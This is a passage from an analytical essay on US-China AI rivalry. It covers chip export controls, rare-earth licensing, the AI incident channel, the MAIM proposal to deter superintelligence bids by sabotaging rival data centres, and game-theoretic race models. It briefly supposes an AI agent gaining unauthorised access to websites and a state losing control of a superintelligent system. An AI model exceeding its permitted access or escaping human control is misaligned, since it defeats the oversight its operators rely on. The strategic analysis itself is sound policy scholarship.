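Defending the chip sales as bargaining also weakens the original signal. If Washington expects to allow sales later in return for a share of the revenue, it gives up little by imposing the control, and a government without resolve would do the same. It is hard to claim that imposing the control showed resolve but that lifting it for money showed nothing. Washington had also justified the controls by saying that advanced chips would strengthen China's military, and taking 25% of the revenue doesn't make the chips any less useful to an army. Beijing could conclude that Washington had exaggerated the danger or would tolerate it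 for a price, and either conclusion would make Washington's next threat less credible.

Another problem with the July 2025 deal is that China only eased its own restrictions on minerals and made no concession about how it develops or uses AI. Beijing could most easily conclude that restricting minerals gets chip controls lifted. The bargaining defence works better for a control that Washington ties from the start to a specific demand about AI, because lifting it once China met the demand would show that the demand was real.

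The American position has remained mixed since then. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 had attracted few Chinese orders. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes the H200 as the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an aggregated news report, President Trump suggested that the US might sell its newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

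Yet on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in third countries. The Biden administration had tried to close this gap with a worldwide rule, but Trump withdrew it in May 2025. According to Head Topics, the new rule required licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States.

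Announcing this just before a summit risked diplomatic damage, which might have made it a convincing signal. But the exemption weakened the signal by sparing many of the American firms that would have borne the cost. Trump also weakened it by telling reporters that he didn't think anyone would want to insult China just before arriving there, and American media reported that he had put off tougher limits. Bessent had complained the week before about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips. A rival could reasonably think that some officials were resolved but the president was less so.

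Comments by two Chinese scholars fit this view. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said Xi had spoken very positively of Trump's role in stabilising relations, and warned against letting domestic politics hold them hostage. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach. Neither scholar speaks for the Chinese leadership, but if Chinese leaders share this view, they learn more from a new control about the Commerce Department or Congress than about what Trump would do in a crisis.

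Beijing's response has a similar weakness. On 17 November it warned of countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, but named no penalty or deadline. The rule took effect two days later, and China's account of the summit did not mention it. A warning this vague is easy to make and easy to defer, so Beijing can't have risked much by issuing it.

### China's refusals and its rare-earth licences

China had already resisted the H20's return. At the end of July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and officials then pressed Chinese firms to avoid it. In August the Financial Times reported that Lutnick had helped provoke this by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. If so, Chinese officials read the sale as an attempt to keep China dependent, although Washington had presented it as a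 concession.

Refusing American chips leaves Chinese AI companies with slower or more expensive computing for as long as domestic chips are worse. Some of that cost is reducible in Quek's sense, because a company that has already moved to Chinese chips loses less if Washington later cuts off supplies. American threats to do so therefore carry less weight.

A China with little resolve might have done the same, though, because governments often steer orders towards an industry they want to build up. Bessent attributed the shortage of H200 orders to China's effort to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. That lag could instead be evidence of resolve, because the further behind Chinese chips are, the more China gives up by refusing American ones, and the harder the refusal is to explain as ordinary industrial policy. Outsiders also can't easily tell how many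 orders the government prevented and how many the companies didn't want to place.

China's rare-earth controls came closer to a classic threat. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences for many goods made outside China, even those containing only small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The ministry would review case by case any uses in the most advanced chips and in AI with military potential. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day. He and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

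The announcement did China little harm, because China suspended the main provisions before they were due to take effect. A government unwilling to enforce the rules could have announced them too, hoping to trade them away. The threat was believable largely because China had begun requiring licences for several rare earths in April 2025, and the resulting shortages stopped production at some foreign car plants. This was good evidence that China could inflict commercial harm and was willing to do so. China also risked a long-term loss, because customers who fear another cut-off look for other suppliers. The Cairo Review essay predicts that Western countries will have to rebuild entire supply chains, which would gradually weaken the threat.

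The truce shows that some concessions are easier to reverse than others. China suspended its controls only until a set date, so they return unless it extends the suspension. Washington did the same with its rule on subsidiaries. But the chips Nvidia has delivered stay in China whatever happens next. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, in September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months beyond its expiry on 10 November, so each can still threaten to restore its restrictions on 10 January 2027.

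Neither Washington nor Beijing seems satisfied with how the other has kept the bargain. Washington says Beijing has not eased supplies to American companies as it promised, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Beijing complains that the US communications regulator has introduced more than 20 measures against China since Busan. These complaints leave each government with less assurance that the other will keep its promises, and so less reason to comply with the next demand.

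Companies also face conflicting American and Chinese rules. An American advisory of 30 November warned that firms could have their assets in China seized under new Chinese regulations if they obeyed American sanctions or export controls. Beijing calls the regulations defensive and says they don't target any particular country. If Beijing enforced them, a company's compliance with American controls would be better evidence of its exposure to each market than of American resolve.

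### Spending that pays for itself

In January 2025 Trump announced at the White House that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other investors intended to spend up to $500 billion over four years on American data centres, in a venture called Stargate. This was a weaker signal than the size of the sum suggests, because a signal's strength depends on what the sender loses, and most of the money was to come from investors who hoped to earn it back.

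In the earlier example of a sunk cost, an unresolved D would pay no more than 30 to deter C. Suppose D spends 40 on a data centre and earns back 35 by renting it out. The net cost is only 5, which an unresolved D would also pay. To signal resolve, D would have to lose more than 30, which means spending over 65 for the same rental income. If the data centre makes a profit, spending on it cannot distinguish the two types, since both would build it even if they had no rival.

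The spending can still affect deterrence because it increases what a state can do, and a rival may respond to that. As a signal, the informative spending is the part with no commercial return, such as computing capacity that a government keeps idle for emergencies or protection that customers won't pay for.

By that test, some smaller Chinese decisions are more informative signals than the largest American building plans. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to stop using foreign AI chips, and that some unfinished projects had to remove those already installed. Replacing a working chip with a worse one has no immediate commercial benefit. It may bring one later if it helps Chinese chipmakers improve, so even this is only partly a sunk cost.

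A rival may also misread commercial spending. The Cairo Review essay warns that if Beijing or Washington thought the other was nearing AGI, it might consider attacking the data centres involved. Companies building data centres to serve customers could then provoke the same fear as a government seeking dominance, and would have no obvious way to show that their purpose was different.

### The talks and the incident channel

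China and the United States held the first session of their AI talks in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had agreed to the talks in Beijing in May. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the session.

Attending US-China AI talks is weak evidence that a government is interested in restraint. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials recommend the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government with no interest in restraint would want that insight too.

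With AI in the trade negotiations, officials can easily exchange a concession on AI risks for one on tariffs or soybeans. This makes a deal easier to reach, but it also makes it harder for either side to present its position on AI as one it would not trade away.

On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's version called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which otherwise differ very little. The White House said the next exchange would occur by November, while the Chinese text said in November. Neither text defined an incident, which is a more serious problem than the differences between them.

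Two months later, much of this was still unresolved. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said that both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place.

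The pledge on military AI is even harder to hold anyone to. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account said more generally that AI should remain under human control. Neither government has explained which decisions the pledge covers or how anyone would check compliance. Any audience would struggle to tell whether either leader had broken his word, so resolved and unresolved governments could both make this promise.

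The incident channel depends less on costly signals. Talk is uninformative when one side gains by deceiving the other, but after an accident both sides may want to prevent a misunderstanding, so a message can be credible even if it isn't a costly signal. CSET compares the channel with the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The recipient would still have to decide whether the sender was passing off a deliberate attack as an accident.

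Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require major AI developers to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. American companies have so far made only voluntary promises on such matters. They agreed with the White House to appoint outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The controls are meant to stop models from gaining unexpected access to computer systems.

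A law that forced companies to report such incidents would be harder for a government to carry out than the September announcements, because companies would resist it and the government would have to keep enforcing it. Using the channel would be harder still, because the first government to report a serious failure by one of its own companies would give its rival details of a weakness. A state that had joined only to gather information would be reluctant to do that.

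## The threat to disable a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it believed the rival was about to build superintelligence, and argued that states could use this threat as a deterrent. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which either superpower could still have destroyed the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

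### How the deterrent is supposed to work

A state that alone had superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that its rivals couldn't match, and perhaps disable their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect major powers to treat a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to their survival. Promises wouldn't do much to reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would take comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

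The route they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics, questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since their AI systems are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country whose research suddenly ran at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

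The threatened responses form an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting near the bottom lets the attacker find out whether a small attack is enough and gives the rival a chance to stop before a larger one.

Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late, whereas under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics who fault MAIM for lacking a reliable means of retaliation are judging it by the wrong standard.

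Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that MAIM is already the default, because the major powers have both the motive and the means to sabotage each other's AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates this description from the recommendation that governments should try to make MAIM work. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, asks why nobody has observed threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls, if MAIM is the default. Perhaps no project has come close enough to provoke an attack, or perhaps the attacks are secret. Either way, a threat deters only if the rival knows about it, and being able to sabotage a project does not amount to threatening to do so.

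The proposal includes several measures to make the situation more stable:

- Governments would tell each other which developments could provoke which responses, and keep discussing where the red lines should be.
- They would avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that might look like preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They would build data centres in remote areas, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
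- They would develop inspections that could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

Some of these measures require a state to leave its own projects exposed. This is a big demand, because a data centre that is easy for a rival to sabotage may also be easy to steal from.

### Seven conditions for success

MIRI uses seven conditions to judge whether MAIM could deter a bid for dominance:

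1. The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It can credibly carry out the threat.
5. It is credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival would gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

These largely match what Schelling required of a threat, except that assurance is missing, and MAIM has trouble with that as well.

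### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has suggested full automation of AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react. If recursive self-improvement took only days or weeks, the rival might have superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursive self-improvement to superintelligence at months to years.

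Even a few months might not be enough, because climbing the ladder takes time. If the defender D needs a month to carry out each step and judge its effect, it can complete only three steps during a three-month recursion, even if it notices the recursion on the first day.

The line is also hard to locate. AI companies already use their models to help with research, and the models' contribution grows gradually. A developer that trains a model to write better software may also make it better at AI research without intending to. Developers can't predict exactly how capable a new model will be, and they often find ways to improve it after training. Delaney describes even self-improving AI as a fuzzy and continuous threshold, which a leading state could approach in steps too small to provoke an attack.

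Hendrycks and Khoja answer that better inspections could eventually support earlier red lines with wider safety margins, and that if all else fails, a state can use a small attack to signal that its rival has gone too far. But the rival then learns where the line is only after crossing it, when the attacker has to compel rather than deter.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Other states could see these more easily, and a rival would still be far from superintelligence when it crossed the line. However, to respect an earlier line, the rival would also have to give up much of its commercial AI, so the threat would have to be stronger.

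### How well states can see each other's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that monitoring is the weakest part of the proposal, and he describes four difficulties with it.

States would mainly watch chips, compute and data centres, but new algorithms and more efficient uses of data could matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials because the Chinese company had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it, and it is spread across many organisations. At least a dozen laboratories are developing frontier models in the United States alone. Spying is also provocative, because a spy checking a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods.

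These difficulties don't affect both countries equally. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, partly because of their poor security. But Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which lets American analysts study them directly.

A state that misreads its rival can miss a real bid for dominance or attack a project that has another purpose. In Arnold's hypothetical example of the second error, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud-computing service and Washington concludes that it is racing to superintelligence.

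High stakes make false alarms more likely. Suppose that missing a real bid would cost D 900, attacking an innocent project would cost it 100, and attacking a real bid in time would cost it nothing. If D thinks the probability of a real bid is p, attacking is the better choice when

p × 900 > (1 − p) × 100,

which means whenever p is above 0.1. Among projects that D judges to be right at this threshold, nine out of ten would be innocent if its estimates were accurate. A rival that held back could therefore suffer an attack anyway, which gives it less reason to hold back.

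Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they attribute the danger to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. This is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM, but it doesn't show that the monitoring condition holds. If a state can't tell whether its rival has complied, it can't make a threat depend on compliance.

Their remedy is inspection, which they expect states to accept under the threat of sabotage. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when sabotage would be justified but is supposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage. To escape the circle, it might have to threaten something else that the rival values, which would be closer to blackmail. There is a gentler way out in Hendrycks and Khoja's account of how deterrence could develop, where states start with the espionage they already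 conduct and add inspections later. That could work if espionage is good enough to sustain the threat in the meantime, but Arnold doubts that it is.

MIRI points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* never precisely defines the line a rival must not cross. The paper lists some critical capabilities, including highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, but doesn't specify how much of each is too much. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines, though they concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

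### Whether sabotage would work

Deterrence by denial makes a rival expect to fail, while deterrence by punishment makes it expect to suffer even if it succeeds. The lower steps of MAIM's ladder are mostly denial, so their credibility depends on how reliably sabotage could stop a project.

MIRI thinks sabotage would mostly cause delays. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version of a model if something goes wrong. Attacks on hardware would have to reach many types of machines run by different organisations. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also criticised Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and one of them later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.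 They argue that the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could strike effectively enough without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A rival could defend itself against all this, but doing so would take time and money that it needed for the race.

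This is good evidence that a state could slow a rival down. Whether a delay is enough depends on how far apart the two sides are and whether both use sabotage. If state C is eight months ahead of state D and D delays it by six months, C's lead shrinks to two months. If C then delays D by six months, the lead returns to eight months and each state has lost half a year.

MIRI reports a similar result from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. MIRI's analyst had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited. Players also risk much less than governments do.

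Delaney thinks China could set American AI back by years if it were willing to use nuclear weapons. But he also thinks each more severe form of attack is much less likely than the one before it, so a rival has the least reason to expect the attacks that are most likely to work.

### Whether a state would dare

Delaney gives several reasons why China might hesitate. It might fear American retaliation, especially for a physical attack on American soil, or hope to catch up by copying American advances. Physical attacks on another country's civilian AI projects would also break current norms, although cyberattacks are common. He adds that the United States might not believe a Chinese threat, since many of China's past "final warnings" had little consequence.

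Some critics also wonder whether governments would understand the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, and military cyber units need little reason to prepare attacks on its data centres, because this is their job even when the stakes are low.

That reply is better evidence of capability than of resolve, because agencies that routinely prepare attacks would do so whatever their leaders intended. The lower steps of the ladder are also weak evidence of resolve, since a state might be willing to interfere with a training run but not to bomb a data centre. A rival would learn more from an attack that exposed the attacker to serious retaliation, but such an attack is also more likely to start a war.

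Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called threats to sabotage a rival's AI unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the rival's bid for dominance is what threatens everyone else. They expect norms to change as governments recognise the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the long run. Until norms change, though, a rival knows that the government threatening it would have trouble justifying an attack on a foreign company's data centre, both at home and abroad.

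### Whether the threat outweighs the prize

The RAND critics object to sabotage as a deterrent because a state that gives up its project under threat loses roughly what it would lose if the attack came. It may as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

The strength of this objection depends on what it costs to try. Suppose that a bid for superintelligence costs C 40 and is worth 960 if it succeeds, and that D's sabotage stops it with probability d. Trying pays whenever

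(1 − d) × 960 − 40 > 0,

so sabotage deters C only if d is above about 0.96. If C can recover the 40 by selling AI services along the way, nothing short of certain failure will deter it.

If the attack would also destroy data centres that C could have kept running for ordinary customers by complying, C is threatened with punishment as well as denial. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on this broader kind of punishment, and warns that such punishment brings a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

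Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. The threat might push the state towards less dangerous methods than full recursion. The state would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it fortified its projects and refused every inspection, others would have more reason to think it wanted dominance. These effects could be valuable, but slowing or exposing a determined racer is less than deterring one. Hendrycks and Khoja also say they don't expect any state to race at all costs once it anticipates such a response, which is the point their critics dispute.

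The remaining condition is that leaders respond to costs and benefits. MIRI suggests that risk-averse leaders might refuse even a gamble that looked favourable on average, which would help MAIM. But it also suggests that leaders who expect ruin if they lose the race might take risks they would normally refuse, or let private companies press ahead for fear that interfering would lose them their only chance of winning. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAD has survived despite strains on its own assumptions, including rationality. However, MAIM requires leaders to give up something they may see as their best hope of safety, whereas nuclear deterrence requires them to refrain from an attack that would probably destroy their own country.

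Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

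0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The figures are one researcher's judgement, and modest changes to them would alter the result substantially. With 80% for each step, the result would be about 51%. Delaney's middle step also requires actual attacks, so the estimate may leave out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which the threat alone is enough.

### What the formal models assume

Three recent models represent the race as a game between two countries. Their conclusions differ largely because their assumptions differ about what happens to a country that holds back.

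*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to managing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by k, which represents dangers such as misuse or loss of control.

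A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses k. With made-up values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Both baseline | One accelerates alone | The other, at baseline | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 60 each | 74 | 26 | 50 each |
| k = 40 | 60 each | 44 | −4 | 20 each |

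When k is 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration. When k is 40, each does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, but will still accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate, so mutual restraint requires each to trust the other.

The model doesn't include sabotage, but the threat of it could change a country's incentive to accelerate. If k is 10, a country gains 14 by accelerating alone. Mutual restraint would be stable if a rival could credibly threaten that country with an expected loss of more than 14, imposed only if it accelerated.

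Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose each country fixes its pace at the start and k is 10. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, restraint is stable as long as it earns about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn 14 more. Restraint gets harder to sustain when AGI seems close. Countries that can change pace could also agree to accelerate permanently if either cheated, but this works only if they can detect cheating, which again depends on monitoring.

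Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts later, when the race is already under way and each country is deciding when to deploy AGI. The winner takes almost everything. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both countries suffer the same catastrophe. Suppose that a safe system is worth V to the country that deploys it and nothing to the other, that deployment costs 40, that the system is safe with probability 0.8, and that a catastrophe would cost each country 500. The expected payoffs are

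deploying first: 0.8V − 0.2 × 500 − 40 = 0.8V − 140

letting the rival deploy: −0.2 × 500 = −100.

Deploying first is better whenever V is above 50. The expected cost of the catastrophe is 100 in both lines, so it doesn't affect the decision. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 175. Tan calls the range from 50 to 175 the "suicide region", because each country deploys there despite expecting a loss. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe to 1,000 raises the upper limit to 300 but leaves the lower one at 50, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone.

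The incentive to deploy first is stronger if each country thinks its own system is the safer one. If each puts the chance that its own system is safe at 0.8 and the chance that its rival's is safe at 0.7, going first seems to save it an expected 0.1 × 500 = 50. That is more than the deployment cost of 40, so either country would rather deploy a worthless system than let the other go first.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, because the other side fears retaliation. In his model, waiting offers no such safety, and a winner with AGI would be too strong for anyone to retaliate against.

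The result depends on assuming that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, each would get zero, which in the suicide region is better than either of the payoffs above. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this kind of assumption in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They accept that racing may make sense for a state that is certain its rival will race, but they find such certainty implausible. They argue that states can influence each other's choice through cooperation and perhaps through carefully designed deterrence.

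Tan's model also leaves out sabotage, so it doesn't refute MAIM, which is meant to supply the missing deterrent through action before there is a winner. Tan finds that a penalty on only the country that deploys would discourage deployment, because it would not cancel out. With the original numbers, an expected penalty of 100 would raise the lower threshold from 50 to 175 and close the suicide region. Successful sabotage would be one such penalty if it came early enough.

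Tan's result on inspections is less encouraging for MAIM. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both countries are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, monitoring could intensify the race, because a country that learns its rival is about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

The third model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes sabotage as a choice. It begins with a single round between the United States and China, which is again a prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but each country prefers sabotage whatever the other does, so in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

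This is a poor outcome for MAIM, even though sabotage is common. MAIM depends on sabotage being a response to a bid for dominance, so that a country can avoid sabotage by holding back. In Root's single round, holding back doesn't protect a country. This resembles what MIRI saw in the tabletop exercises, where both sides suffered from sabotage and neither stopped.

| Model | What each country chooses | What it expects if it holds back | Result |
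|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | How fast to develop AGI | Safety from the extra risk, if its rival also holds back | A race if the prize outweighs the shared risk; otherwise restraint is possible |
| Tan | When to deploy AGI | Its rival deploys and imposes the same risk | Deployment even at an expected loss |
| Root | Whether to cooperate or sabotage | Sabotage by its rival | Mutual sabotage |

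Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The finding on repeated rounds differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, who show that repetition can support restraint when the benefits of restraint in the meantime are large enough. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. This result is closer to the view of Abraham and colleagues than to that of Tan, for whom a larger catastrophe makes no difference because holding back does not prevent it.

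Two of the models also leave out the problem of credibility. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information about benefits and risks, and in Tan's model no country's resolve is hidden from its rival. A threat of sabotage can be added to either model as a penalty of a given size, as above, but neither model can show how a state would convince its rival that it was willing to carry out the threat.

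## Secrecy and attribution in threats of sabotage

The lower steps of MAIM's ladder are covert, which creates two problems that open threats don't have. A state that shows its rival how it would sabotage a data centre also shows the rival what to fix. And after an intrusion, the victim may not know who was responsible, or whether anyone intended it.

### When it pays to show a hidden capability

Most weapons still work after an enemy learns about them, but some may not. Green and Long (2017) call these "clandestine capabilities" in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. In the 1960s, for example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret to the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover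 some of the tracking ability it had lost.

A clandestine capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Announcing the capability isn't very convincing, because a state without it could make the same announcement. Demonstrating it is convincing, but may let the rival develop a defence.

Suppose D has found a way to disable C's main training cluster, with a 90% chance of working if C doesn't know about it. As in the original worked example, C gains 60 if its project succeeds and loses 40 if D stops it, so C holds back only if it thinks D's chance of stopping it is above 0.6. D will certainly attempt the sabotage if C goes ahead, and would lose 100 if C succeeded.

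| What D does | Chance that the sabotage works | What C does | D's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the capability | 90% | Goes ahead, unaware of the danger | 10 |
| Demonstrates it, and C can fix most of the weakness | 20% | Goes ahead | 80 |
| Demonstrates it, and C can fix little of the weakness | 70% | Holds back | 0 |

A demonstration is worthwhile for D only if the sabotage would still work more than 60% of the time after C had done its best to prevent it. If C needs two years to fix the weakness but expects to finish its project in one, D can demonstrate the capability and still deter C for as long as it needs to. D also risks less if it has a second method that C doesn't know about. If that method works 70% of the time, D's expected loss after revealing the first is at most 30, even if C goes ahead.

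Green and Long likewise advise governments to ask whether a capability is unique and how easily the rival could counter it. They say the United States concealed CANOPY WING, an alleged programme from the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, which let it show that the Soviets were lying about the attack. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and changing the communications would have been expensive for the Soviets.

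*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) applies the same reasoning to long peacetime competitions. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that earlier scholars had concentrated on crises and wars, when secrecy is most valuable. In a long competition, impressing rivals and allies may be worth some loss of military advantage.

The contest over AI is mostly a long peacetime competition, but some methods of sabotage are still not worth revealing. A flaw in the software that manages a training run is probably like the weaknesses CANOPY WING exploited, because a developer could fix it quickly after learning of it. A data centre's dependence on outside power is much harder to remove, but the rival already knows about it. The safest threats to demonstrate may therefore be those that depend least on secrecy.

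A state can sometimes show what a capability does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s by letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them misleading details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. Part of this account comes from one of the deception's architects, and Green and Long claim only that the deception may have strengthened deterrence. This would be harder to do with a cyberattack, because the attack may leave traces that show the victim how it worked.

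A state could also give vague hints, but their effect is hard to predict. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that sends noisy signals about its ability to retaliate. The signals deter the attacker in some equilibria, but in another the defender benefits by luring the attacker into attacking more.

Secrecy can also weaken a threat within the government making it. So few American officials have access to the most secret programmes that, even in classified war games, many players must trust that a capability exists and will work. Green and Long report that one wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Leaders may struggle to plan a threat around something they know so little about. Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users never get to practise with it in realistic conditions.

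### Sabotage without a signature

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project as a warning needs the rival to recognise the warning. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, shows how this can fail. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that the centrifuges malfunctioned for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. Sabotage that the victim mistakes for bad engineering can delay a project, but the victim won't learn from it which activities the saboteur wants to deter.

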